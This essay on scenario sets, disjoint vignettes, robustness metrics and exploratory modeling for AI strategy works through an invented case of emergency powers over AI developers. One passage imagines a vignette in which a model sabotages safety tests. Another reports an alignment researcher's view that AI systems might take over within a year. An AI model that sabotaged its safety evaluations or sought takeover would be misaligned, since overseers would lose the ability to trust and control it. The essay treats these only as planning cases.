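# Scenario sets, disjoint vignettes and exploratory modeling for AI strategy under deep uncertainty

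## When is a forecast not enough for AI strategy?

Scenario planning and exploratory modeling help people make decisions about a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write down several possible futures, or use a computer to generate thousands, and ask how a proposed policy would fare in each. Oil companies, armed forces and water agencies have worked this way for decades. People who work on AI strategy, the choices that governments, developers and funders make to prepare for much more capable AI, are now interested in the approach too. People in this field disagree about how AI will develop, how likely each path is and which outcomes matter most.

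A government may have to decide now whether to create emergency powers over AI developers, which might let a ministry order a company to stop training a model and send inspectors into its data centers. Passing the law and hiring people who can tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one could easily take two years. If AI systems take over most AI research in 2027, a government that waits until then to begin will be too late. If that change comes in the 2040s, a government that acts now will have paid for an agency with little to do and given later governments a way to pressure companies they dislike. The natural first step is to ask forecasters when the change will come.

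### Risk and deep uncertainty

A forecast is enough for some choices. An insurer that sells fire cover knows how houses burn, has records of how often they do, and measures the loss in money. It doesn't need to know which house will burn next. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is uncertain but everyone involved accepts the same model, odds and way of measuring losses.

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them.

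We can use invented numbers to show how each kind of disagreement affects the emergency-powers decision. Suppose the powers cost 1 unit to build and would prevent 20 units of harm if AI surpasses human experts before 2028, which has probability p. On an expected-value calculation, the government should build them if 20p > 1, which means p must be above 5%. Now suppose a party in the legislature objects that idle powers invite abuse, and puts that harm at 10 units in every future where the emergency never comes. The condition becomes 20p > 1 + 10(1 − p), and the threshold rises to about 37%. If an engineer then points out that a stop order would work only half the time, since a company could move the work abroad, the threshold rises to 55%.

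Forecasters supply p and nothing else in this calculation. If every credible forecast put p at 80%, the government could build the powers without settling the other two arguments, and if every one put it at 2%, it could drop them. A forecast stops being enough when the remaining disagreements, about the odds or about anything else, can carry the decision across the bar. (Expected value is only one yardstick. Planners who face deep uncertainty often look instead for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many futures by a stated measure.)

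### How far apart the AI forecasts are

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organization. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The largest recent survey of AI researchers used a stricter milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task. The median answer in 2023 was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from 2022. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, the median moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

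On its own, the 13-year revision might just be a reasonable response to news. But the review also reports that changing how a survey frames the question, with the definition held fixed, can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. Rewording the question can therefore change a forecast as much as a year's worth of evidence. Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about both timing and danger.

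The AI Futures Project, a small team that does nothing but forecast AI, might be expected to do better than surveys, which are slow and broad. It wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, and it revises its estimates every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous estimate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

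In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In the hypothetical calculation above, that range is well above the 5% threshold, and both of the other thresholds fall within it.

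The team inferred that AI was already speeding up progress at one company by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. They took this as a sign that something in their model was wrong, though an outcome that unlikely can also occur by chance. They could not confidently identify the error.

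Using this forecast to decide on emergency powers raises a further problem. The powers are meant for deliberately slowing AI development, but the 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast therefore describes a world in which the government has either not created the powers or not used them.

### What is happening now is also in dispute

The biggest reason for the November revision was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had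 between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The "twice" estimate is very uncertain. METR estimated a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's internal capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't do much to reduce this uncertainty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that even with full access, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

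In the same month that METR was finishing its work, Google came to a different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components of the work were being automated while humans remained involved. By the end of November the emphasis had changed. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

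All of these statements could be true, since they concern different companies, were made weeks apart, and "end-to-end acceleration" is a higher bar than useful help. But a minister who asks whether AI has begun to speed up AI research will hear yes about one leading developer and no, or lately something like yes, about another. The two have no common measure that would settle the question, even though it is about the present and should be easier to answer than one about 2047.

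Even if everyone accepted METR's estimate, they would still disagree about what follows from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, rejects the forecast that the AI Futures Project built on METR's findings, despite having earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed those findings. Tadepalli argues that AI that excels at AI research may still be unable to beat experts in every other field, because that could require data from those fields that nobody has collected. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its evidence can't settle this question. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the report was strongly persuasive that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately persuasive that progress would then keep accelerating to superintelligence, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit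 progress later.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions two weeks after METR published. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, and a long list of others were skeptical. These people had mostly read the same document, but they disagree about how the system works. This is the first of the three things that parties to a deeply uncertain decision cannot agree on, and another survey of their opinions would not resolve the disagreement.

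They also disagree about values. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently and choose opposite policies. AI strategy is therefore deeply uncertain on all three counts.

### What forecasts still do well

Forecasting is still useful. Sarma and colleagues find predictive signal in some of the inputs, since trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws (the regularities by which models improve as developers add computing power and data) have held up well. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have also all moved toward earlier dates. A government whose plans assumed that little would happen before 2060 would be ignoring decent evidence.

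Specific forecasts can also be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in February and found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November the same group calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two results use different measures and don't contradict each other, but a ministry that had relaxed its timetable because of the February grade would have had reason to reconsider by November.

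Forecasts are weakest as a guide to action. Sarma and colleagues argue that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend using forecasts to lay out a range of futures to prepare for, as defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, is more critical, arguing that prediction-based methods can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. Lempert advocates the alternative to these methods, and the criticism seems too strong for something like next year's supply of computing power, but about right for the arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher.

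### Three ways to test a policy against many futures

A coherent scenario set is a handful of scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures, that differ along the same declared axes. Each axis is an important and uncertain factor with stated extremes. For the emergency powers, the axes might be the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) and the number of leading developers (one or many), which gives four futures. Legislators can then compare the futures on the same factors and ask whether a stop order that works on one company would still work on ten, but they can easily forget factors that are not on an axis.

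Disjoint vignettes are short, concrete futures that planners choose because they are unlike one another. In one, thieves publish a stolen model a week before an election. In another, investment in AI collapses and a foreign fund offers to buy a bankrupt developer's data centers. In a third, a company's engineers report that their model has sabotaged safety tests, and the company denies it. These futures share no story or pair of axes, and each would test a different clause of the emergency law. The drawback is that nobody can tell what the collection leaves out by looking at it, because the vignettes aren't arranged on a grid where gaps would show.

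In exploratory modeling, analysts build a computer model of the situation and run it under many combinations of assumptions to learn where a policy succeeds or fails, without trying to predict which combination is true. They might vary the speed of progress, the delay between a warning and a stop order, and the share of computing power outside the country, then look for what the failures have in common. This tests far more possibilities than four scenarios or a dozen vignettes can. But the results depend on the equations being right, and no run can show the effect of a factor the model leaves out.

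Arguments about these methods tend to go wrong because "coherent" has two senses. The first is that the parts of a single scenario do not contradict each other. A future with both a worldwide, fully enforced ban on training large models and an open race to train the largest one is incoherent in this sense, and therefore useless. The second is that all the scenarios in a set vary along the same axes. Disjoint vignettes give up only this second kind of coherence. The stolen model and the bankrupt developer each have to make sense as a story, but the two stories need not be related. Exploratory modeling keeps a version of both kinds, since every run uses the same equations and varies the same inputs.

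All three methods should be judged by whether they reveal where a policy fails, in time and in a form that changes the decision. Timing is a serious constraint in AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A government waiting for that warning before drafting its emergency law could have lost almost four months without knowing it.

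The form of the answer matters as much, because a legislator needs to know what to amend. "The powers fail whenever more than six weeks pass between the warning and the order" identifies the clause that needs rewriting, while "the powers fail if progress is fast" does not.

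## What makes a policy robust?

Almost any serious policy fails in some future, so a legislator whose stress test turns up failures still has to choose, perhaps between a law that does very well in most futures and badly in one, and a law that does passably in all of them. Which law counts as robust depends on how planners combine the results from different futures into a single verdict, and there are several standard ways to do that.

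### Four measures and one table

This example compares three versions of a law on AI developers. Policy A is a light registration scheme, B is the full set of emergency powers, and C is halfway between them. In scenarios 1 and 2, AI progress is slow or moderate. In scenario 3, AI takes over AI research within a year or two. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret | Share scoring at least 5 |
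|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | **6.33** | 1 | 4 | 2/3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 | **3/3** |
| C | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.67 | 3 | **2** | 2/3 |

Write u(p, s) for the score of policy p in scenario s, and n for the number of scenarios. The last four columns are then:

- The equal-weight average, (1/n) × Σ u(p, s), summed over the scenarios. The highest average wins.
- The worst score, the minimum of u(p, s) over the scenarios. Choosing the policy with the best worst score is the "maximin" rule.
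- The largest regret. Regret in a scenario is the best score any available policy gets there, minus this policy's score. The policy whose largest regret is smallest wins.
- The share of scenarios in which u(p, s) ≥ t, where t is a threshold for "good enough". Decision theorists call this satisficing, and the highest share wins.

A policy's regret in a scenario is how far its score falls short of the best available score. The best scores in the three scenarios are 10, 8 and 5. Policy C falls 2 short in each, so its largest regret is 2. Policy A has no regret in scenarios 1 and 2 but falls 4 short in scenario 3, and policy B falls 5 short in scenario 1.

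So A does best on the average, C on regret, and B on both the worst score and the threshold. If an adviser reports that "the analysis found C to be the most robust option" without saying which measure the analysis used, the minister learns very little.

### Where the measures part ways

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks eleven such measures into the same three steps. The analyst first decides whether to count raw scores, regrets, or only pass and fail, then chooses which scenarios to use, such as all of them or only the worst, and finally combines the results into one number. The choice of scenarios largely determines how cautious a measure is. Maximin uses only the worst scenario and is very cautious, while the average uses all of them and is moderately cautious.

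An older rule, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, makes the level of caution adjustable. It scores each policy at α times its best result plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α runs from 0 (pure pessimism) to 1 (pure optimism). In the table, B scores highest when α is below 0.4, C between 0.4 and 0.5, and A above 0.5, so a fairly small change in optimism can shift the choice from B to C to A.

McPhail and colleagues suggest measuring robustness with a threshold where the system has a hard constraint, such as a city not running out of water, and with regret where the worry is overspending on infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. They also suggest more cautious measures where failure would be more severe. People argue about the emergency powers partly because they raise both worries, an AI disaster and an idle agency.

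Choosing the threshold needs as much care as choosing the measure. Policy B meets a threshold of 5 in every scenario but a threshold of 6 in none, so raising the threshold by one point moves it from first place to last. The threshold also matters in real cases. In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020), Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues modeled hundreds of water users in the Upper Colorado basin and found that robustness varied a lot between users, and for the same user depending on how much shortage counted as acceptable. A security ministry and an AI developer would presumably set different thresholds too, and a single "robustness score" for the law would hide that difference.

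If one policy scores higher than another in every scenario, none of the four measures can rank it lower. Planners should check for this first, since it could spare them from arguing over which measure to use.

### The make-up of the scenario set is a weighting

Without scenario 3, A has the best average (9), the best worst score (8) and no regret. A threshold of 5 no longer separates the three policies, because they all clear it in both remaining scenarios, but only A clears a threshold of 7 in both. Anyone who excludes scenario 3 as too far-fetched has therefore more or less chosen A.

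Adding scenarios can also change which policy wins. Suppose the planners split scenario 3 into two versions, one where a private company automates its research and one where a state laboratory does, with the same scores in each. Fast progress now makes up half of the set, and all three policies average exactly 5. If they add a third version, B wins because A's average drops to 4.2 and C's to 4.6, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The planners never wrote down a probability, but the number of scenarios they included for each kind of future weighted the averages as probabilities would.

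Adding copies of a scenario doesn't change a policy's worst score or largest regret, but a single extreme scenario can determine both. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on water management in which including a few extreme scenarios could change the solution and lead to costly or risky decisions. AI scenario sets contain many extremes, so this is a concern for anyone using maximin on them.

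An analysis that runs thousands of futures on a computer still weights them. Analysts commonly sample each uncertain factor evenly across its plausible range, reasoning that the results then won't depend on anyone's view of the odds. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, tested this "scenario neutrality" on flood protection along the lower Po in Italy, where nobody knows exactly how high the water must rise before a given levee breaks. They ran their model on evenly sampled futures, then multiplied the weight of each run by f/h, where h is how densely they had sampled that kind of future and f is how likely a particular expert might think it is. They could therefore test any number of beliefs without rerunning the model. Different beliefs changed both the robustness of the flood measures and their ranking.

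A study of the Colorado River, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, found much the same. It sampled river conditions in four ways, based on recent history, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a range spanning all of these. The ranking of water users by robustness changed depending on which sample was used.

There is decent evidence that changing the scenarios need not change how policies rank. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, took a standard test problem about a town that pollutes a lake and compared 4,611 pollution plans across 300 sets of scenarios. Changing the set often moved the robustness values by more than 10%, but for most measures it barely changed the order of the plans. They warn that the result may be specific to their case. The order probably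 held because the plans' values rose and fell together. They don't in the invented table, where A is the best policy in two scenarios and the worst in the third. An AI policy that trades gains in slow futures against safety in fast ones seems closer to the table than to the lake problem, though nobody has run the equivalent test.

A practical remedy is to report the weight at which the best policy changes. If scenarios 1 and 2 are equally likely, policy A has the best average until scenario 3 has half the weight, and policy B has the best average after that. Legislators then only have to agree on whether scenario 3 should have more or less than half the weight.

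### Why not just assign probabilities?

If the scenario set works as a hidden set of probabilities, an expected-value reasoner will ask why we don't drop robustness, state the probabilities openly, multiply them by the value of each outcome, and choose the policy with the highest total. The philosopher John Broome's advice for climate policy is to stick with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values." The question matters to people who fund work on AI risk. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money), calls such calculations the movement's favored approach but argues that they are often the wrong tool for the long term.

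The case for expected value is strong. One can always assign at least rough probabilities, and the merits of a choice depend on them even if they are left unstated. On the scores in the table, preferring B to A makes sense only for someone who gives scenario 3 a chance of at least 3/7, or about 43%. A ministry that believes this should say so, so that others can challenge it. If it thinks the chance is 10%, with the other two scenarios equally likely, choosing B gives up 3.2 points on average in exchange for a score of 5 in every scenario.

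The scores can also capture much of the appeal of caution. Suppose A's score of 1 in scenario 3 stands for a catastrophe that should be scored −20. Choosing by the plain average then means selecting C instead of A, without any special rule. Someone who finds the average reckless may have given the catastrophe too high a score.

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad give the best reply to Broome's advice in *Tough enough?* (2022), which examines whether "robust satisficing", choosing what does acceptably across the widest range of possibilities, is a sound norm for long-term policy. Their main worry is that a policy can be optimal on someone's best-guess probabilities and still be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

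The AI Futures Project's 35–65% range for AI that beats top experts before 2028 shows how this could happen. If that is the probability of scenario 3, and the other two scenarios split the rest evenly, A beats B by 1.2 points at 35% and B beats A by 1.2 at 65%. At the midpoint of 50%, all three policies tie at 5, so a ministry that relied on a single estimate near there could change its choice of law by rounding differently. If there is good reason to believe 50%, an expected-value reasoner can fairly answer that the choice doesn't matter much and that the ministry should look for better evidence. But if 50% is only the middle of a range that nobody can narrow, the tie comes from using the midpoint, and choosing either A or B could be a clear mistake on odds that informed people hold.

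Defenders of expected value have a sharper objection, which Mogensen and Thorstad take seriously. A rule that counts the futures in which a policy succeeds has to weight those futures, equally or otherwise, and either choice seems to bring in probabilities implicitly. The share of futures that clear a threshold is the average of a score that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. So a satisficer who counts futures behaves exactly like an expected-value maximizer who thinks all the futures are equally likely and cares only about passing.

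One response is to count probability distributions instead of futures, and ask under how many of the credible ones a policy has an acceptable expected score. The statistician Leonard Savage also objected to this kind of move, on the grounds that if the ministry is half confident in the 35% estimate and half confident in the 65% one, it does have a single probability, 50%. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the evidence itself may be vague. The right state of mind would then be the whole range, rather than uncertainty about which estimate in it is true, and the share of the range that favors a policy would not be a probability.

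They are unsure how many people this will persuade. They also point out that specialists in deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also doesn't help anyone who counts futures, as most applied work does, because exactly one of those futures will happen. The objection seems right about counting futures, and planners who do this should defend their implicit weights as openly as a forecaster would.

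### Good enough, or best most often?

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that under severe uncertainty trying to maximize may be self-deceptive, and that people should seek an acceptable outcome under the widest set of circumstances. But one could equally call a policy robust if it is *best* under the widest set. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed this in the 1960s, using probability distributions as the circumstances. A has the highest expected score in about 73% of the possible ways to spread probability across the three scenarios, B in 24% and C in under 3%, so Starr's rule favors A. Satisficing at a threshold of 5 favors B, which scores 5 whatever the probabilities.

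Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to voting systems, with each distribution as a voter. Starr's rule is like an ordinary election, in which everyone names one favorite, and satisficing is like approval voting, in which everyone ticks all the candidates they can accept. Ordinary elections are vulnerable to vote-splitting. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, but if the ballot offers two versions of the mix, they split 30–30 and the tax wins with 40%. Voters who can tick both versions avoid this. This advantage is important in policy analysis because there is no natural limit to how finely an analyst can divide one policy into variants.

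The advantage holds only if the threshold stays the same when the list of options changes, and thresholds based on regret don't. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret has the same weakness. Suppose the table gains a policy D that scores 0, 0 and 9. D ranks last on all four measures, but it raises the best available score in scenario 3 from 5 to 9. C's largest regret then rises from 2 to 6 while B's stays at 5, so adding a bad option that nobody will adopt changes the choice from C to B. Lempert and two colleagues defended regret in 2003 on the ground that leaders want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight beside the alternatives. Leaders do want that, but it is a weak reason to let the presence of D determine which law is chosen.

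Mogensen and Thorstad add that an absolute threshold suits global catastrophes better than one based on regret. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and nothing could have stopped it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

Their overall verdict is cautious, partly because a voting system without thresholds might do better than approval voting. The norm also has no track record, because the policies in question take so long to play out that nobody has yet seen their final outcomes. The same is true of the rival methods.

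### A fixed policy and one that adapts

A, B and C are fixed policies, meaning the government picks one and keeps it. Suppose instead that it starts with A, watches for signs of fast progress, keeps B ready, and switches in time if those signs appear. It would lose 1 point for the watching and preparation. This policy scores 9, 7 and 4. Its average of 6.67 is higher than A's, and its largest regret is 1, which is lower than C's. B still has the highest worst score and is the only policy to reach 5 in every scenario.

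Whether flexibility is worth its drawbacks depends, again, on the scenario set. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in airport planning, in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and worse when they covered a wide one. The score of 4 in scenario 3 also depends on the warning arriving and the government acting on it. If the government misses the warning, the policy scores 9, 7 and 0, which is worse than A in every scenario.

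## How is a coherent scenario set built from axes?

Every measure of robustness depends on which scenarios are in the set, so a stress test can only find failures that occur in at least one of them. According to Schultz, Crews and Lum (2012), in *Scenarios*, the most widely used way to build a set is to cross two uncertain factors to make a grid, or scenario matrix. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) credits the technique to Pierre Wack, who worked at Shell in the 1970s, and its popularity partly to Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Schultz and colleagues instead credit Jay Ogilvy with inventing it.

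### Two axes, four stories

Planners begin with a focal question, such as whether to create emergency powers over AI developers. They list the driving forces that could affect the answer. *How to build foresight scenarios* (2006) sorts these forces into social, economic, political and technological. Some, such as the two years it would take to pass the law and hire inspectors, are close to certain and belong in every scenario. Planners rank the rest by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are. The few that rank high on both are the critical uncertainties.

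Two of these, such as the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, become the axes, and crossing their extremes gives four cells. The axes should be able to vary independently. The speed of progress and the amount companies spend on chips would probably rise and fall together, so planners who crossed them would struggle to write a believable story for two of the four cells.

For each cell, someone writes a story of how the world gets there from today, and the planners work through what the policy would do in that world. They also agree on signposts, which are observable developments that suggest one of the stories is starting and so give a reason to review the plan. For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses advances in AI with the development of workers' skills, and calls the cell where both go well "Supercharged Progress".

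Planners cross the factors because one factor can change the effect of another. For example, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, notes that someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but if safety is an easy problem, the earlier date might be better. The group contrasts this approach with Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which had 486 possible combinations of factors. Hua and Belfield mostly tested the law against one factor at a time, which kept the work manageable but couldn't reveal interactions between factors.

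A two-axis matrix leaves out most of what could affect the emergency powers, such as whether a stop order can reach computers abroad. Each extra yes-or-no axis doubles the number of cells, and Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through them by hand at around four to six factors.

### Sifting a larger grid

Morphological analysis handles more factors by listing every combination of their levels and removing those that the analysts judge inconsistent. The analysts save work by judging pairs of levels instead of whole combinations. If a worldwide training ban can't coexist with an open training race, they can remove every combination containing both. Nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs, and the gap grows quickly as analysts add factors.

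Ruling out a few pairs of conditions can eliminate many scenarios. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies the method to the long-term future of civilization, to guide astronomers looking for signs of technology on other planets. Rejecting 8 of 20 pairs of economic, political and social conditions left three scenarios.

Checking pairs can miss a contradiction that appears only when three factors are combined. It also reduces each relationship to acceptable or unacceptable, so it can't show several weak influences adding up to a strong one. Cross-impact balance addresses both problems by scoring influences and summing them. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the method with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Experts score how strongly each person's opinion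 promotes or hinders each possible opinion of every other person, usually from −3 to +3.

Suppose Tom is indifferent while Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Helen's view pushes Tom toward agreement by 3, and Max's pushes Tom away from it by 2. Agreement therefore scores +1 for Tom, indifference 0 and disagreement −1. Tom "should" agree, so the combination is inconsistent. In general, a scenario z is consistent if, for every factor j and every alternative level l of that factor,

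Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where Cᵢⱼ(a, b) is the score for how strongly level a of factor i promotes level b of factor j. Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, and a planner would have trouble seeing that from the individual scores.

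In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), Schweizer and Kriegler used this method to score the emissions scenarios that the UN's climate panel had published in 2000, which used four main storylines arranged on two axes. The storylines varied widely in internal consistency. Experts writing plausible stories had also underrepresented futures with very carbon-intensive development, which matter a great deal for climate policy.

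Cross-impact balance is itself biased toward stability. It accepts a combination when no factor is under pressure to change, which suits a slow-moving energy system better than a few years of rapid AI progress. The scores also come from experts, and *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) warns that panels can neglect extreme events. The paper adds random shocks to the method to test whether the consistent scenarios survive when the world departs from what the experts described.

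### The UK's five scenarios

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science used morphological analysis and workshops to build a set of AI scenarios for 2030, as described in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Staff chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extremes, making 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed incoherent or implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

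The check therefore removed 19 combinations, and the vote removed eight more that had passed it. Even the check mixed two standards, since it rejected both incoherent futures, which contradict themselves, and implausible ones, which contradict the judges' current and possibly mistaken beliefs.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) also deliberately excluded any future that was "largely benign or favourable". The scenarios assumed no new UK policy, so that departments could test policies on them, and most of the experts thought good outcomes would need policy. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but a minister testing emergency powers on the set would not see a future in which highly capable AI turns out well without them. The burden of keeping unused powers and the temptation to abuse them count most against such a law in that future.

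The June 2026 update added such a scenario, "Augmented Growth", to balance the set. The 2023 version had treated job losses as part of adoption, but GO-Science made them a separate axis in the update to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects employment. "Augmented Growth" combines fairly high adoption with much less displacement of workers, a combination that is easy to overlook when a single axis covers both.

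Six axes on five-point scales give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but the update again has five scenarios. In these, GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI is used more widely. It acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, for instance if access is tightly restricted, but no scenario in the set combines the two. This is a serious gap for the emergency powers, because a company that keeps its most powerful model for internal research would combine high capability with low adoption, and inspectors would have the most to find there.

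### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published its filtering rules in enough detail for outsiders to check them. Its researchers started with 25 factors and kept nine that they considered relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of one another. They dropped public backlash, for example, because it works mainly by influencing other factors, such as the chance of a treaty. They dropped companies' security against theft for a similar reason, although a ministry worried about stolen models might have wanted to keep it.

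They defined each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. For "Automated AI R&D", for instance, the answer is yes if AI agents can speed up the entire research process at least threefold. They then listed four rules for excluding combinations. The last column, calculated from their definitions, shows how many of the 512 combinations each rule removes when applied alone.

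| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI research not automated, and no reliable method for aligning AI with its developer's goals | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable | 128 |
| One developer a year ahead of all others, a US lead over China of under a year, and no multilateral safety agreement | These can't all hold while companies lead development | 64 |
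| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 128 |
| Escalated US–China race without automated AI research | AI would not become enough of a security priority | 128 |

The rules overlap and together leave 210 combinations. The researchers sorted these into about ten groups by similarity, asking which groups were "must-have" and whether a variation really changed the story. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judging similarity and importance, and very little from testing for contradictions.

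Only the rule about the front-runner excludes something close to a logical contradiction, and even that rule removes a possible future. If one developer is a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, the front-runner can't be American, but it could be Chinese. Read literally, the rule excludes a long Chinese lead without a treaty. GO-Science treats China overtaking the US as a real possibility in the decade after its slowest scenario.

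The rules also raise the share of combinations in which AI research is automated, from half of the 512 to four-fifths of the 210 that remain. Part of this increase is harmless, because the alignment rule mainly merges futures that the Centre saw no need to tell apart. The rest comes from the US–China race rule, which removes hostile futures only where progress is slower.

### Checking the exclusions against events

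The exclusion of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is the hardest to defend. The Centre says it dropped capable open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse was more useful for planning and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. (The notation beside this rule marks guardrails against misuse as absent, which would remove the opposite case, but the explanation is clear and the count is the same either way.)

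Anyone who uses the set to test a ban on open models will probably judge the ban too favorably. The ban's main downside is the loss of cheap, adaptable AI in a world where nobody would have misused it catastrophically, and the rule excludes that world from the set. The same effect appeared in the previous section's invented table, where dropping one scenario was enough to make the law the preferred option.

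Events have so far been closer to the excluded case than to its opposite. GO-Science reports that China became the leader in open-weight systems after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model in January 2025. The Centre counts misuse as large-scale if it causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. No publicly known misuse of an open model has caused deaths or damage on that scale, though an effect on an election would be hard to detect. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Centre defines an open model as powerful only if its training took more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and worse misuse may follow as open models improve.

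Excluding scenarios with a US–China race but no automated research depends on the causal claim that governments would not escalate until AI was rapidly improving itself. But governments can act on what they expect, and a ministry that thinks automated research is two years away has a reason to start racing now.

Later evidence casts some doubt on this rule without clearly refuting it. The AI Futures Project inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up at one company, well short of the Centre's threefold threshold. Months before that estimate, GO-Science had described a US policy that put growth and global leadership ahead of safety. This may not amount to an escalated race by the Centre's definition, which requires both governments to have launched huge projects aimed at a decisive strategic advantage. GO-Science evidently found the combination plausible enough to include something close to it in its "Open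 Frontier" scenario, where geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of computing power while AI research is only partly automated.

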